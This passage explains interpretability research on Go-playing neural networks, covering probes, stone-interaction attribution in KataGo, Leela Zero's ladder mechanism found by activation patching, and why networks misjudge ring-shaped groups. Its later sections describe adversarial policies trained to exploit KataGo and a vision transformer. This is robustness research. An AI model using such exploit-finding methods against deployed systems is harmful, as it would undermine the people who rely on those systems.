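The program may do this because its training rewards a win regardless of how many moves it takes. In one position from its own games, Black has three bridges that guarantee a connection, and the program rates practically every move as winning. When Lovering and colleagues had it play on from there 100 times, it took more moves than necessary in 49 of the games. Yet the program reliably defends a bridge when the game depends on it. The pattern can therefore be present in the network but have little influence on the move when the result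 is not in doubt.

Go programs with the same training objective could ignore a working ladder when they have a large lead, so ignoring one doesn't prove that a program has misread it. A fair test needs a position in which the ladder decides the game.

If the program also searches, passing such a test does not prove that the network has read the ladder. In Hex, play improved before probe accuracy did. Lovering and colleagues conclude that search seems to find the patterns first, and that the network learns them later by copying the search's choices.

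They also found that probes read a pattern best in the last layers when using it wins the game at once, but in the middle layers when it is only a step towards a later win. This complicates the idea that simple Go patterns belong in early layers and abstract ones in late layers. An eye that decides a current fight and an eye in a quiet corner might be easiest to read at different depths, even though Tomlin and colleagues' rule gives both the same label.

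Neither the probes nor the tests of play directly link recognising a pattern to playing it well. Lovering and colleagues did not check whether the program misplays a pattern because the network did not recognise it. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a stronger test that researchers have used on Othello models. They change the network's internal values until the probe's output matches a different board, leave the input unchanged, and check whether the network now predicts moves that are legal on the new board. Nanda reports that this works with the linear probe. The closest equivalent in Go is an experiment on Leela Zero's ladder channel.

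### Stones that matter only in combination

It is also possible to bypass the internal values and measure how the output depends on the stones. In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023), Zhou, Tang and colleagues did this for KataGo's value network, which was convolutional at the time. They removed stones from the board in every possible combination and recorded how White's chances changed. They measured these chances as

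v = log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability that White wins. A v of 0 means an even game.

The interaction of a set of stones S is the part of the score that appears only when all of them are present:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T).

The sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty one. |S| and |T| are the numbers of stones in S and T, and v(T) is the score when, of the stones under study, only those in T remain. Stones outside the study stay on the board. In an example with invented numbers, three white stones, a, b and c, together make a group safe, while any two of them achieve little.

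| Stones on the board | Score v | Interaction I |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| c | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| a and b | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| a and c | 0.3 | 0 |
| b and c | 0.2 | 0 |
| a, b and c | 1.5 | 1.0 |

For all three stones, the formula gives

1.5 − 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 − 0 = 1.0.

White wins about 60 percent of the time with only a and b, and adding c raises this to 82 percent. Most of the increase comes from the combination of all three, not from c alone. The interactions in the last column add up to the full score of 1.5.

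But in some Go positions, either of two ladder breakers would save a group, so the second adds nothing. If the score is 1 whenever at least one breaker is present, the formula produces three effects, 1 for each stone and −1 for the pair. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a second type of interaction, which takes effect if any stone in the set is present, so that a single effect of 1 replaces these three. An optimisation divides the score between the two types to keep the total size of all effects small.

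The number of boards the method needs doubles with each added stone, so ten stones require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 boards and twenty would require more than a million. Zhou and colleagues studied ten stones at a time, five of each colour, and treated the rest as background. On 50 positions from KataGo's games against itself, more than 90 percent of the interactions were small, and about 100 to 250 of the roughly 2,000 possible interactions were enough to explain a position's score.

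This simplicity comes partly from the method, because the optimisation favours few, small effects. Zhou and colleagues also corrected the score for boards with many more stones of one colour, because this imbalance had produced large effects for big sets of stones, and they tried an extra penalty on sets of six or more. The complete list of interactions reproduces every score by simple arithmetic, so the small number of interactions that matter is more informative than the close match with the network's output.

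Even 100 interactions are too many for a player to study, so the researchers looked for combinations of stones that recur in many of them. They credited each combination with its own interaction plus a share of the interaction of every larger combination that contains it. In the invented example, the pair a and b would receive its own 0.1 plus two thirds of the trio's 1.0, or about 0.77.

Professional players helped choose 50 such combinations and compared the results with their own judgement. The results often matched their judgement. In one position, each of two overlapping sets of three stones helped White more than all four stones together, and the players confirmed that one of the stones was a wasted move. In the same position, however, one set of three stones favoured White by 1.00 and another, which shared two of those stones, favoured Black by 1.15. The players could not explain either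 number. On another board, adding a black stone to a set shifted its effect towards White, although the players considered the stone valuable.

Zhou and colleagues hope that people can learn new shapes from such cases. The disagreement could also mean that KataGo misjudged the position, or that the method divided the credit in a way that has no meaning in Go. Playing the positions out with deep search would help distinguish these possibilities. The professionals co-wrote the paper, so their agreement is not an independent check.

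The method is attractive for studying ladders because a distant breaker should show up as an interaction with the stones under attack. But removing the breaker can also change the ladder information in KataGo's input, so the interaction could come from the program's hand-written ladder code rather than from anything the network has learned. Leela Zero or ResTNet would therefore be a better network to study.

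*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) is based on a different output of KataGo, its forecast of who will own each point. To check that the results don't depend on quirks of this forecast, the researchers compared it with Leela Zero, which doesn't produce one. They had Leela Zero play each position to the end 200 times and averaged the final ownership.

### Patterns that nobody has labelled

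These probes can find only patterns that someone thought to look for. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) have language models propose the patterns. The model writes a short program that returns true or false for a board, and the method keeps the program if it returns true more often on winning positions than on losing ones. For Go, KataGo evaluated 200,000 positions. One of the resulting patterns compares the two players' endangered stones, counting a stone as endangered if its group has at most two liberties.

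Press and Golubev then tested the patterns on new positions, some of which differed from the good ones mainly by a later mistake. The score is the lowest accuracy on any of three kinds of position. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 0.159 when it simply proposed patterns for each position and 0.314 with the new method, which is still low. The researchers say they did not test whether the patterns match the engine's internal reasoning. But each pattern is a program that can label any number of boards, so it could serve as the target of a probe.

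A sparse autoencoder starts from the network instead. It is a small network that translates the internal values x into a longer list of features h and then reconstructs x from them. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025), which applies the method to an Othello model, gives the quantity that training reduces as

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁,

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term penalises errors. The second, the sum of the features' sizes, pushes most features to zero on any given board, and λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers then look at the boards on which a feature is active and try to name it.

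*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) tests verbal descriptions of sparse features in a chess network. The researchers turned the descriptions into rules and compared the rules with the features' activity. When a feature was active, its rule was usually satisfied, even for rare tactical patterns. But some features were inactive on many boards that fitted their descriptions, because the network had split one human concept into several narrower features.

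As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a sparse-autoencoder study of a Go network, and the analysis of ResTNet's ladder head is the only recent probe of such a network that is easy to find. Sparse-autoencoder features could split by direction, just as attention heads could. A feature for one of the four ladder directions would be active on only about a quarter of ladders, so a researcher who compared it with the rule "there is a ladder" might dismiss it.

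## How Leela Zero reads a ladder

Some Go programs can beat the best human players and still misplay ladders. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. In some of these games, its estimated chance of winning dropped suddenly, which Tian and colleagues see as a sign of weaknesses such as poor handling of ladders. The professionals gained an advantage in this way but could not keep it.

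Tian and colleagues collected 100 games with ladders from an online server for Go programs. They took the decisive position from each game, added its rotations and reflections to make 800 positions, and tested the program on them throughout its training. Its rate of mistakes generally fell while training adjusted the weights in steps of constant size, rose when the steps became smaller, and then fell again. The program still made mistakes late in training. More search generally helped, but some mistakes remained even when the program used 6,400 rounds of search per move instead of 1,600. In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still cited these mistakes as an example of the flaws in programs trained like AlphaZero.

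The 100 ladders were difficult, so the program probably handles ordinary ladders better. The test also measured the network and the search together. Search has trouble with ladders because they are long. According to xela's forum post *How LZ reads out ladders*, reading one can take about 60 moves. Each round of search adds one new position, so the program needs at least 60 rounds to follow that line, plus more for the alternatives along the way.

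A policy network that could recognise a ladder's outcome without searching would save this effort, but the policy is trained to imitate the search. If the search usually stops before the ladder ends, the policy probably learns little about how ladders end.

Tian and colleagues suspect the deeper cause is that convolutional networks lack the right inductive bias for ladders. On this view, the networks' design doesn't make a general rule for ladders easy to learn, so they memorise specific situations instead. Tian and colleagues did not test this idea, which would require looking inside a network.

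### Why KataGo would hide the mechanism

Many Go programs avoid the problem by working out ladders outside the network. KataGo's author, posting as lightvector in *A new run of KataGo released*, explains that one of the network's input grids marks all stones that the opponent can capture through an unbroken series of threats. Ordinary code finds these stones by playing out the chase on a copy of the board, so the network only has to learn how to use the result. This fits KataGo's general approach, since Wu argues that game-specific methods still make training more efficient, even though programs can become superhuman without them.

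KataGo's input includes a grid that gives the ladder's outcome, so moving a ladder breaker changes both the stones and that grid. If the probability of the ladder move then falls, the network may have taken the answer from the grid instead of working it out from the stones. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* therefore examines Leela Zero, whose input has no such grid, although KataGo is probably the stronger program.

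It is unclear whether KataGo's 2026 transformers still receive the ladder grid. AI Sensei, which uses the strongest of them, mentions the new design but not its inputs. A researcher should check the code before interpreting any attention map of a ladder, because a head might only be passing on the answer from the grid. If the grid is still there, the researcher could test how much the network depends on it by erasing the grid, leaving the stones in place, and checking whether the policy still distinguishes between ladders that work and ladders that fail.

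### Fifty pairs of boards

Du generated 50 pairs of boards with the start of a ladder. One board in each pair had a ladder breaker and the other did not. Black was always the attacker and always moved next, while the locations of the ladder and the breaker varied. For each board, Du recorded, without using search, the natural logarithm of the policy's probability for the move that continues the ladder.

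The average was −0.925 without a breaker and −3.375 with one. Converted back, these are probabilities of 39.7 and 3.4 percent, so the move is nearly twelve times as likely when the ladder works. (Because the average is over logarithms, the percentages are geometric means and can differ from ordinary averages.)

Leela Zero clearly distinguishes ladders with a breaker from ladders without one, though the difference is not all-or-nothing. Without a breaker, the policy typically gives the ladder move about 40 percent of the probability. Giving the rest to other moves isn't necessarily a mistake, since a working ladder is not always the best move on the board. With a breaker, the ladder move gets about 3.4 percent, which is still about twelve times the 0.28 percent that each point would get if the policy had no preference.

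Du considers it harmless to make Black the attacker every time, because the network's input separates the current player's stones from the opponent's. One reader of the study objected that the input also has to indicate which player is Black, since White receives extra points for moving second. This probably matters little for a ladder, and repeating the test with the colours swapped would show whether colour affects the result.

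The next step was activation patching. Du ran the network on the board without a breaker but replaced some of its internal values with those from the board with the breaker. The effect of such a patch is

(patched − clear) / (breaker − clear),

where all three terms are log probabilities of the ladder move. "Clear" is the result without a breaker, "breaker" is the result with one, and "patched" is the result after the copying. An effect of 0 means that the copied values made no difference. At 100 percent, they lowered the probability of the ladder move as much as a real breaker would.

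### Channel 118

Measurements on pairs of layers showed that the first five residual blocks (layers 0 to 4 in Du's numbering) had a very large effect on the ladder move and worked differently from the rest. Copying channel 118 alone in these layers had an effect of 79.9 percent. The next largest effect was 15.7 percent, from channel 244.

The patch changes 5 × 19 × 19 = 1,805 of the about 3.7 million numbers that the 40 blocks output, or roughly one in 2,000.

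The formula can be turned around to find the resulting probabilities. For channel 118, the log probability after the patch is

−0.925 + 0.799 × (−3.375 + 0.925) ≈ −2.88,

which corresponds to a probability of about 5.6 percent. The table gives the same calculation for channel 244.

| Values copied from the board with the breaker | Effect | Log probability of the ladder move | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
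| None | 0% | −0.925 | 39.7% |
| Channel 244, layers 0 to 4 | 15.7% | −1.31 | 27.0% |
| Channel 118, layers 0 to 4 | 79.9% | −2.88 | 5.6% |
| All | 100% | −3.375 | 3.4% |

How important each channel looks depends on the scale. In percentage points, channel 118 accounts for about 34 points of the 36-point difference between the two boards (94 percent), and channel 244 for about 13 points (35 percent). Channel 118 is by far the more important on both scales, but channel 244's effect is minor only on the logarithmic scale.

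The effects of different channels are also not shares of a fixed total. Another reader pointed out that even an effect of 100 percent would not prove that a channel is the only one that matters, because some parts of the network may have negative effects. For example, one part could have an effect of 120 percent and another −20 percent. Channels can also interact, so the 79.9 and 15.7 percent do not imply that all the other channels together account for the remaining 4.4 percent.

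The experiment shows that the signal a ladder breaker leaves in channel 118 is enough to make Leela Zero largely abandon a working ladder. Du reports this effect only for copying from the board with the breaker to the board without it. Copying in the other direction would test whether the signal is also necessary.

Still, patching channel 118 provides stronger evidence than a probe can, because it changes Leela Zero's top move. ResTNet's ladder probe showed only that ResTNet contains information about the ladder's outcome.

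### How early the signal can form

Information in Leela Zero moves at most two points per block. On one of the boards in the study, the breaker is so far from the ladder that information about it needs at least four blocks to reach the ladder move's point. By layer 4, the values in channel 118 differ drastically between the boards with and without the breaker. The signal therefore forms about as early as the network's design allows.

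This speed is informative because the policy network learns to copy a search. Du wanted to know whether such a network does a kind of search internally, working through the chase move by move. When plotted, some channels seemed to show the ladder being played out, but patching showed that they had no causal role in the choice of the ladder move. Du concludes that Leela Zero probably reads ladders with simple heuristics.

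A rough count supports this conclusion. A ladder takes four moves, two by each player, to cross each diagonal line, so it takes about 30 moves to reach a breaker seven or eight lines away. The network has eleven convolutions by the end of the fifth block, so a move-by-move simulation would have to fit nearly three moves into each one.

A much simpler calculation could produce a signal at this speed. Suppose one channel marks white stones, and a filter adds the value of each point's lower-left neighbour to the point's own value. A white stone on C3 then leaves a mark on D4 after one convolution, on E5 after two, and on G7 after four. If a ladder were about to run from G7 to the lower left, the mark at its starting point would already indicate a white stone in its path, although the network had not simulated any moves.

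This is a constructed example, and Leela Zero's method must be more complicated, because a breaker can lie beside the diagonal and a black stone nearer to the ladder can change the outcome. Du traced the signal in channel 118 back through the connections that feed into it and found 154 important layer-channel pairs, out of 1,024 possible pairs in layers 0 to 3.

| Layer | Important channels |
|---|---|
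| 0 | 41 |
| 1 | 58 |
| 2 | 37 |
| 3 | 18 |

Some channels appear in several layers, so the 154 pairs involve only 89 different channels. Together, the pairs have an effect of 31.5 percent, about two fifths of the 79.9 percent from patching channel 118 itself. This would lower the probability of the ladder move from 39.7 to about 18 percent. Most of the calculation that produces the signal therefore remains unexplained, even though the signal ends up in one channel.

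Channel 118 also has a limited range in the first five blocks, because eleven convolutions carry information only eleven lines. If a ladder starts near Q16 and the breaker is on D4, twelve lines away, no information about the breaker can reach the start of the ladder by layer 4. Leela Zero would have to combine the information in later blocks, and the signal for such long ladders might look quite different. Patching the same channel in later layers, on boards sorted by the breaker's distance, would show whether the signal simply arrives later.

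### From the signal to the move

The policy head doesn't read the early signal directly. Du established this by path patching each layer's direct connection to the output. This method treats the network as a sum of separate contributions, but Leela Zero's blocks return rectifier(x + F(x)), and the rectifier prevents a clean division. Du therefore rewrote each block's contribution as

G(x) = rectifier(x + F(x)) − x.

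The block's output is then x + G(x), as before, and the network becomes a sum. If x is 2 and F(x) is 1, the rectifier leaves their sum, 3, unchanged, so G(x) is also 1. If F(x) is −5 instead, the rectifier turns −3 into 0, so G(x) is −2.

Layers before layer 10 have almost no direct effect on the ladder move. Most of the middle layers contribute a little, although layers 17 and 24 seem to contribute nothing, and the direct effects grow towards the end of the network. The early layers therefore influence the move mainly by changing what later layers compute. Examining only the direct connections to the output would miss channel 118's role in the first five blocks.

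Some late layers counteract the others by making the network less confident in the ladder move when there is no breaker. Researchers have seen similar behaviour in the language model GPT-2. One explanation is that these layers prevent overconfidence, which training penalises because the policy has to match the search's probabilities. If the search chooses a move 40 percent of the time, a policy that gives it 90 percent is penalised even though the move is good. Du leaves open whether this explanation is correct.

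The influence also spreads across many channels. When Du patched each of the 256 channels at every layer, 152 of them, more than half, had an effect of at least 1 percent. Another 91 had an effect between 0.1 and 1 percent, and 13 had an effect of less than 0.1 percent. Du nevertheless takes the small effects of these 104 channels to mean that a major part of the network has nothing to do with ladders.

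Du decided that a full map of the mechanism's important connections would take too much computation, and that such a large diagram would explain little anyway. Each of the network's 40 blocks has two routes, one through its convolutions and one around them, so there are 2⁴⁰ paths, or about 1.1 trillion. Treating each channel in each layer as a separate component gives 10,240 components, compared with 156 in the GPT-2 study that inspired Du.

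### A breaker without a ladder

Channel 118 seems to indicate that something in a certain direction would interfere with a ladder if there were one. It does not detect the ladder itself. When Du moved one of the black stones to remove the ladder, the policy changed completely, but the values in channel 118 stayed almost the same. Another part of the network must recognise the start of a ladder, and later layers must combine the two pieces of information.

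Du also writes that the network more or less records its judgement of the ladder in a single feature. That claim is too strong, because the feature hardly changes when the ladder disappears. Elsewhere Du calls the feature a "breaker indicator", which fits the evidence better.

This distinction affects the choice of labels when using a probe to look for the same mechanism. Channel 118 might score poorly on the label "there is a ladder here", because it is also active on boards without ladders. It might match "a white stone lies ahead on this diagonal" much better. All 50 pairs contain a ladder, so the difference between these descriptions showed up only on boards without one.

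It is still unknown which arrangements of stones activate the channel. A researcher could test this by placing one white stone on each empty point in turn and comparing how strongly the channel responds to each stone with whether that stone breaks the ladder. If the channel also responded to stones that just miss the ladder's path, it would be a rough warning rather than a precise calculation.

### The other diagonals and longer ladders

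The results for channel 118 apply to ladders that run from the upper right to the lower left. Leela Zero handles all four diagonal directions about equally well but has a separate mechanism for each. Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver Hayman, who worked on this part of the project, found that each of the other directions seems to have its own breaker indicator, which also forms early and has a large effect. Du gives no figures for these indicators.

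A ladder can also start in different ways, for example with two stones side by side or one above the other, but Du found that this makes no difference to the mechanism. This fits the board's geometry, because reflecting a ladder across its own diagonal turns a horizontal pair into a vertical one without changing the ladder's direction. The board's eight symmetries therefore produce only four ladder directions, which four indicators can cover.

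Tian and colleagues tested 800 positions, with each ladder direction equally common, but they report a single mistake rate, which could hide differences between directions. If ELF OpenGo also has a separate mechanism for each of the four directions, one could be worse than the others at a given point in training. Splitting the mistakes by direction would show this without access to the network's internal values.

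Leela Zero also reads ladders much less reliably when the part already on the board falls outside a narrow range of lengths, so the boards in the study use only two starting lengths. The drop is surprising for longer ladders, where less of the chase remains. Du suspects a lack of training examples, since players almost never play a ladder out in real games.

This gives some support to Tian and colleagues' idea that convolutional networks memorise specific situations, since a general method for reading ladders should not fail because a few more moves are already on the board. But the ladders and breakers in the 50 pairs appear in varying places, and the same channel has a large average effect. Leela Zero therefore seems to have learned something more general than a list of positions, but less general than the rule a beginner learns.

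Older versions of the network could help explain how this happened. According to Du, Leela Zero could not read ladders at all a few years before the study, and xela had already compared how older and newer versions treat the same ladder. Repeating the patching experiment on versions from different stages of training could show when channel 118 took on its role and whether the four indicators appeared together or one at a time. If they appeared one at a time, some versions should read ladders well in some directions and badly in others.

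## Groups that form a ring, and why networks misjudge them

Leela Zero's ladder mechanism works on most boards but becomes unreliable when a ladder has an unusual length. Go networks have a similar but more serious weakness when a large group closes into a ring. In this constructed position, B is a black stone and W is a white one.

```
8   .  W  W  W  W  W  W  W  .  .
7   W  B  B  B  B  B  B  B  W  .
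6   W  B  W  W  W  W  W  B  W  .
5   W  B  W  .  W  .  W  B  .  W
4   W  B  W  W  W  W  W  B  W  .
3   W  B  B  B  B  B  B  B  W  .
2   .  W  W  W  .  W  W  W  .  .
1   .  .  .  .  W  .  .  .  .  .
    A  B  C  D  E  F  G  H  J  K
```

Black's 20 stones form a ring around 13 white stones, and more white stones surround the ring from outside. The inner white group has two eyes, D5 and F5, so Black cannot capture it. The ring has no eyes and only two liberties, E2 and J5, and Black gains no new ones by playing on either. If the white stones outside are safe, White can capture the whole ring in two moves. A beginner can work this out, but some of the strongest Go programs have rated such rings as safe until just before losing them.

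### An attacker that builds rings

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo rather than to play well in general. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies during search. An early version won by tricking KataGo into passing too soon, which worked only when KataGo used little or no search. They blocked that trick with a simple rule and trained a new attacker, which learned to build rings. Training it used about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo.

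The attacker won all 1,000 games against KataGo playing without search, and 97.3 percent of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search visits per move. Even at 10 million visits, KataGo lost 72 percent of 50 games. Yet a novice on the research team beat the attacker, which ranked at about beginner level on the KGS server.

In one game that Wang and colleagues describe, KataGo plays Black and its estimated chance of winning passes 90 percent before move 10. At move 20 the attacker starts a small square group that a strong player would consider dead. From move 74 the attacker slowly surrounds the black stones around this group, and those stones link up into a ring. Until move 189, Black could save the ring with a move that someone with a few months' experience might find, but KataGo plays elsewhere and loses it. In games like this one, KataGo's value network typically estimates its chance of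 winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often stays wrong until one move before the capture.

The same attacker won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. It was still predicting KataGo's replies, so these low rates don't show that the other two networks judge rings much better. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method from the game records and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, without help from a computer. Other people have used the method against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. Wu also ran Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on test positions and found the same misjudgement in all three programs. He told Scientific American that strong Go programs are superhuman on average but not in the worst cases.

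### Counting the same eye twice

According to Wu, a convolutional network assesses a group by passing running totals from stone to stone, since each layer connects only neighbouring points. At each stone, the network adds that stone's contribution to the total from one side and passes the sum to the other. This counts everything once on an open chain, but on a ring the totals travel all the way round and the network counts the same thing again.

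A toy version with eyes shows how this happens. Number the stones in order and let eᵢ be the number of eyes next to stone i. After t steps, the totals that reach stone i from its two sides are

aᵢ(t) = eᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ₋₁(t − 1) and bᵢ(t) = eᵢ₊₁ + bᵢ₊₁(t − 1),

both starting at zero. The stone's count is eᵢ + aᵢ(t) + bᵢ(t). Now take 20 stones with a single eye next to stone 1. In the chain, stones 1 and 20 are the ends. In the ring, they touch.

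| Steps | Chain: count at stone 1 | Chain: count at stone 11 | Ring: count at stone 1 | Ring: count at stone 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 40 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 80 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 8 |

Every count on the chain settles at the correct value of 1. On the ring, stone 11 reaches 2 after only ten steps. It is ten stones from the eye in both directions, so it receives two messages about the same eye and adds them up. Two eyes make a group permanently safe, so this count is enough to misjudge the ring before any message has gone all the way round. The KataGo network in the main experiments has 40 blocks with two convolutions each, which leaves room for up to 80 steps. A trained network is unlikely to count this exactly, but a small error could be enough for it to misjudge the group.

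To avoid the error, the network would have to track which eyes it had already counted, which takes more memory and a more complicated calculation. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1 percent of ordinary games, so learning to do this would help the network little in training. Small rings, such as the eight stones around a one-point eye, are not a problem because they are very common and a few layers can cover the whole shape.

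### Why eyes are easier to study than liberties

Wu first described the mechanism in terms of liberties, and the arithmetic is the same. But he recommends starting with eyes when looking for it inside a network, because a strong network probably doesn't count liberties literally.

Expert players care more about "fighting liberties", the number of moves an opponent would realistically need to capture a group. Suppose a group has two liberties, an eye and a point where an attacking stone could be captured immediately. The opponent first needs an extra move to protect that stone, so the group has three fighting liberties. The number can also depend on which enemy group it is racing against, perhaps four against one and six against another, and a ko can make any whole number meaningless. A probe trained on literal liberties might therefore fit poorly even if the network counted fighting liberties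 well.

A network that overcounts eyes should make the same confident mistake in many different positions, because two eyes are enough for a group to live whatever surrounds it. The effect of overcounting liberties depends more on the surroundings, since a group without eyes will lose to enemy groups that have two eyes each, however many liberties it has. KataGo's input also includes liberty counts, so the network has less need to work them out by passing totals along a group.

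### Evidence from broken rings

In the diagram, replacing the black stone on E7 with a white one opens the ring. Black's remaining 19 stones are still connected, with no eyes and the same two liberties, so they are still dead. Wang and colleagues made small changes like this to three positions. The changes didn't affect which groups were safe or what the best move was, but in two of the positions they greatly altered many KataGo networks' evaluations.

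*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online explainer of the attack, objects that miscounting on rings cannot be the full explanation, since KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group has liberties on its inside. In reply, Wu points out that the error disappears when the ring is opened, even if the inner group remains surrounded. The error also occurs whether most of the liberties are inside or outside the ring. This makes the ring the likely cause, but it doesn't show what the network counts, or whether it counts anything.

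In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, RobertJasiek, who started the thread, asks how anyone could know this without taking the network apart. Wu agrees that it is not proven. His evidence includes an older experiment with networks too shallow to carry information across the board. These networks' predictions of who would own each point showed an eye's effect spreading along a group and then fading, so that more distant stones in the group no longer counted as definitely alive. This supports the idea that networks pass information about eyes from stone to stone, but not that they count it twice. Wu is more than 70 percent confident in the general explanation.

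The simplest eye-counting explanation may not fit the original attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes a later attacker that got KataGo to form a ring with an eye, and contrasts this with the original attack. If the original rings had no eye, counting eyes twice would still give zero. The network might instead treat the enclosed stones as dead and their space as a future eye, which it could then count more than once. It might also be overcounting fighting liberties.

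### Looking inside the network

Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's internal values on boards with intact and broken rings. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed strongly across the whole board. The same channels stood out when they compared the network with a later version that had trained on ring positions. As a control, they made a similar change to a board on which the ring was already broken, and these channels did not stand out.

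The channels therefore respond to something closely related to the ring, but the miscounting probably happens elsewhere. A count passed from stone to stone should appear along the group. These differences cover the whole board, as they would if global pooling had already spread a judgement everywhere. The network's values also begin to diverge from those of the later version well before layer 26, most clearly from around layer 21. The researchers did not copy the channels from one board to the other, so it isn't known whether the channels influence the evaluation.

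A more direct test would be to train a probe on open chains only, to read the number of eyes at each stone, and then apply it to rings with one eye. If Wu is right, the reading should rise to two or more on rings, first at the stones farthest from the eye, and in later layers when the ring is larger. Opening the ring should return the reading to one. The experimenter could then copy the values along the group from the open board to the ring and check whether KataGo's forecast for those stones changes from safe to captured.

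Testing networks on rings with no eyes and no space for a future eye would distinguish the two versions of the hypothesis. A network that overcounts eyes should evaluate these rings correctly, while one that overcounts liberties could still get them wrong.

### Training on ring positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from ring positions, many of which Wu had prepared by hand. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 400 of its games against a new KataGo network at 1,600 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47 percent of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

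KataGo's developers added more positions, but Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker that beat the May 2024 network in 56 percent of games at 65,536 visits. They also ran nine rounds of their own. In each, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained a new attacker against KataGo. The last attacker still won 42 percent of games at 65,536 visits. All nine attackers used rings, which differed mainly in their size, their position and the stones inside them. For a human, the defence is essentially the same each time. KataGo seems to have learned defences against particular kinds of ring, but no general rule.

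### Whether attention cures the fault

There is good reason to hope that attention would help, because a head can collect information from an eye directly, so the number of routes along the group makes no difference. Suppose a head gives each eye a score of 3 and every other point a score of 0. On a full-size board, one eye then receives about 5 percent of the attention weight and two eyes together receive about 10 percent, whether the group is a chain or a ring. Later layers could compute the number of eyes from that total.

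But the head must also exclude the eyes of other groups, which requires information about which stones are connected. The network could work this out by passing information from neighbour to neighbour, but it might then learn the same shortcut as a convolutional network. When Wu proposed the hypothesis in 2023, he said he had no idea whether transformers would do better.

Tseng and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit research institute FAR.AI, built the Go-playing vision transformer mentioned earlier to find out. It has 16 layers with six heads each, and each token covers a two-by-two square of points. They trained it only on games it played against itself. The transformer lost 2.5 percent of games to the original attacker at 512 visits. After they trained the attacker against it, the transformer lost 78 percent of games, even at 65,536 visits. More search usually makes the attack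 harder, so the difference in visits cannot explain the increase.

The retrained attacker's games resemble earlier ones. *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, describes a game in which the attacker prepares its inner group by move 49. The transformer completes a ring around that group at move 248, and by move 283 the ring can't be saved. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a ring.

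Attention spans the whole board, so distance doesn't explain the failure. The transformer also misjudged a ring on an 11x11 board. As a control, Tseng and colleagues trained a ten-block convolutional network in a similar way. It was highly vulnerable to the attacker trained against the transformer, so the weakness that attacker exploited isn't specific to attention. But the convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, so the transformer may have been slightly more robust.

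### Why ResTNet did better

Ju and colleagues got a more encouraging result from ResTNet. They compared their two 19x19 networks, one convolutional and one mixed, on 24 games between the original attacker and KataGo, each of which contained a ring. The convolutional network had an average squared error of 2.58 when forecasting who would own the ring's stones at the end, compared with 1.07 for the mixed network.

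Ownership is either 1 or −1, so this error is 0 for a confident correct forecast, 4 for a confident wrong one, and 1 for a forecast of 0, which means "undecided". The convolutional network therefore did much worse than it would have by always forecasting 0, while the mixed network did about as well as it would have that way. If all the forecasts were fully confident, these averages would mean that the convolutional network was wrong about 65 percent of the time and the mixed one about 27 percent.

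Ju and colleagues had each network play the original attacker 30 times from each of 24 openings that already contained a ring. The attack succeeded in 70.44 percent of the 720 games against the convolutional network and 23.91 percent against the mixed one. The paper's margins of error, about three percentage points, assume that all the games are independent. If games from the same opening always ended the same way, the margins would be closer to 18 points, but the gap of more than 46 points between the networks would still be clear.

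| | FAR.AI's vision transformer | Mixed ResTNet |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | All 16 layers | 3 of 10 blocks |
| Points per token | 4 | 1 |
| Training games | Its own self-play | Human games |
| Start of the test games | Empty board | Ring already on the board |
| Losses to the original attacker | 2.5% | 23.91% |
| Losses to a retrained attacker | 78% | Not tested |

The two results are compatible. The ResTNet result shows that a network with some attention can handle a fixed set of rings much better than a similar network without it, but FAR.AI's result shows that attention doesn't stop an attacker from finding rings that work. The attacker used against ResTNet had learned to exploit KataGo, and nobody retrained it against ResTNet. Ju and colleagues leave new attackers to future work.

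ResTNet and its convolutional counterpart faced the same attacker, so the lack of retraining doesn't explain ResTNet's advantage. Playing style might explain part of it. Wang and colleagues noticed that an early KataGo network often survived because it made many defensive moves when far ahead, apparently without recognising the danger. But ResTNet also forecast ownership better, which suggests that style isn't the only reason for its advantage. Chance differences in training could also have contributed, as in the tests of playing strength.

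Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause of these misjudgments and suggest self-play training as a likely candidate, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore such positions. Yet ResTNet's convolutional network learned from human games and still misjudged most of the rings. Large rings in danger are very rare in both human games and ordinary self-play. This supports the part of Wu's explanation about missing training data, though the part about convolution now looks too narrow.

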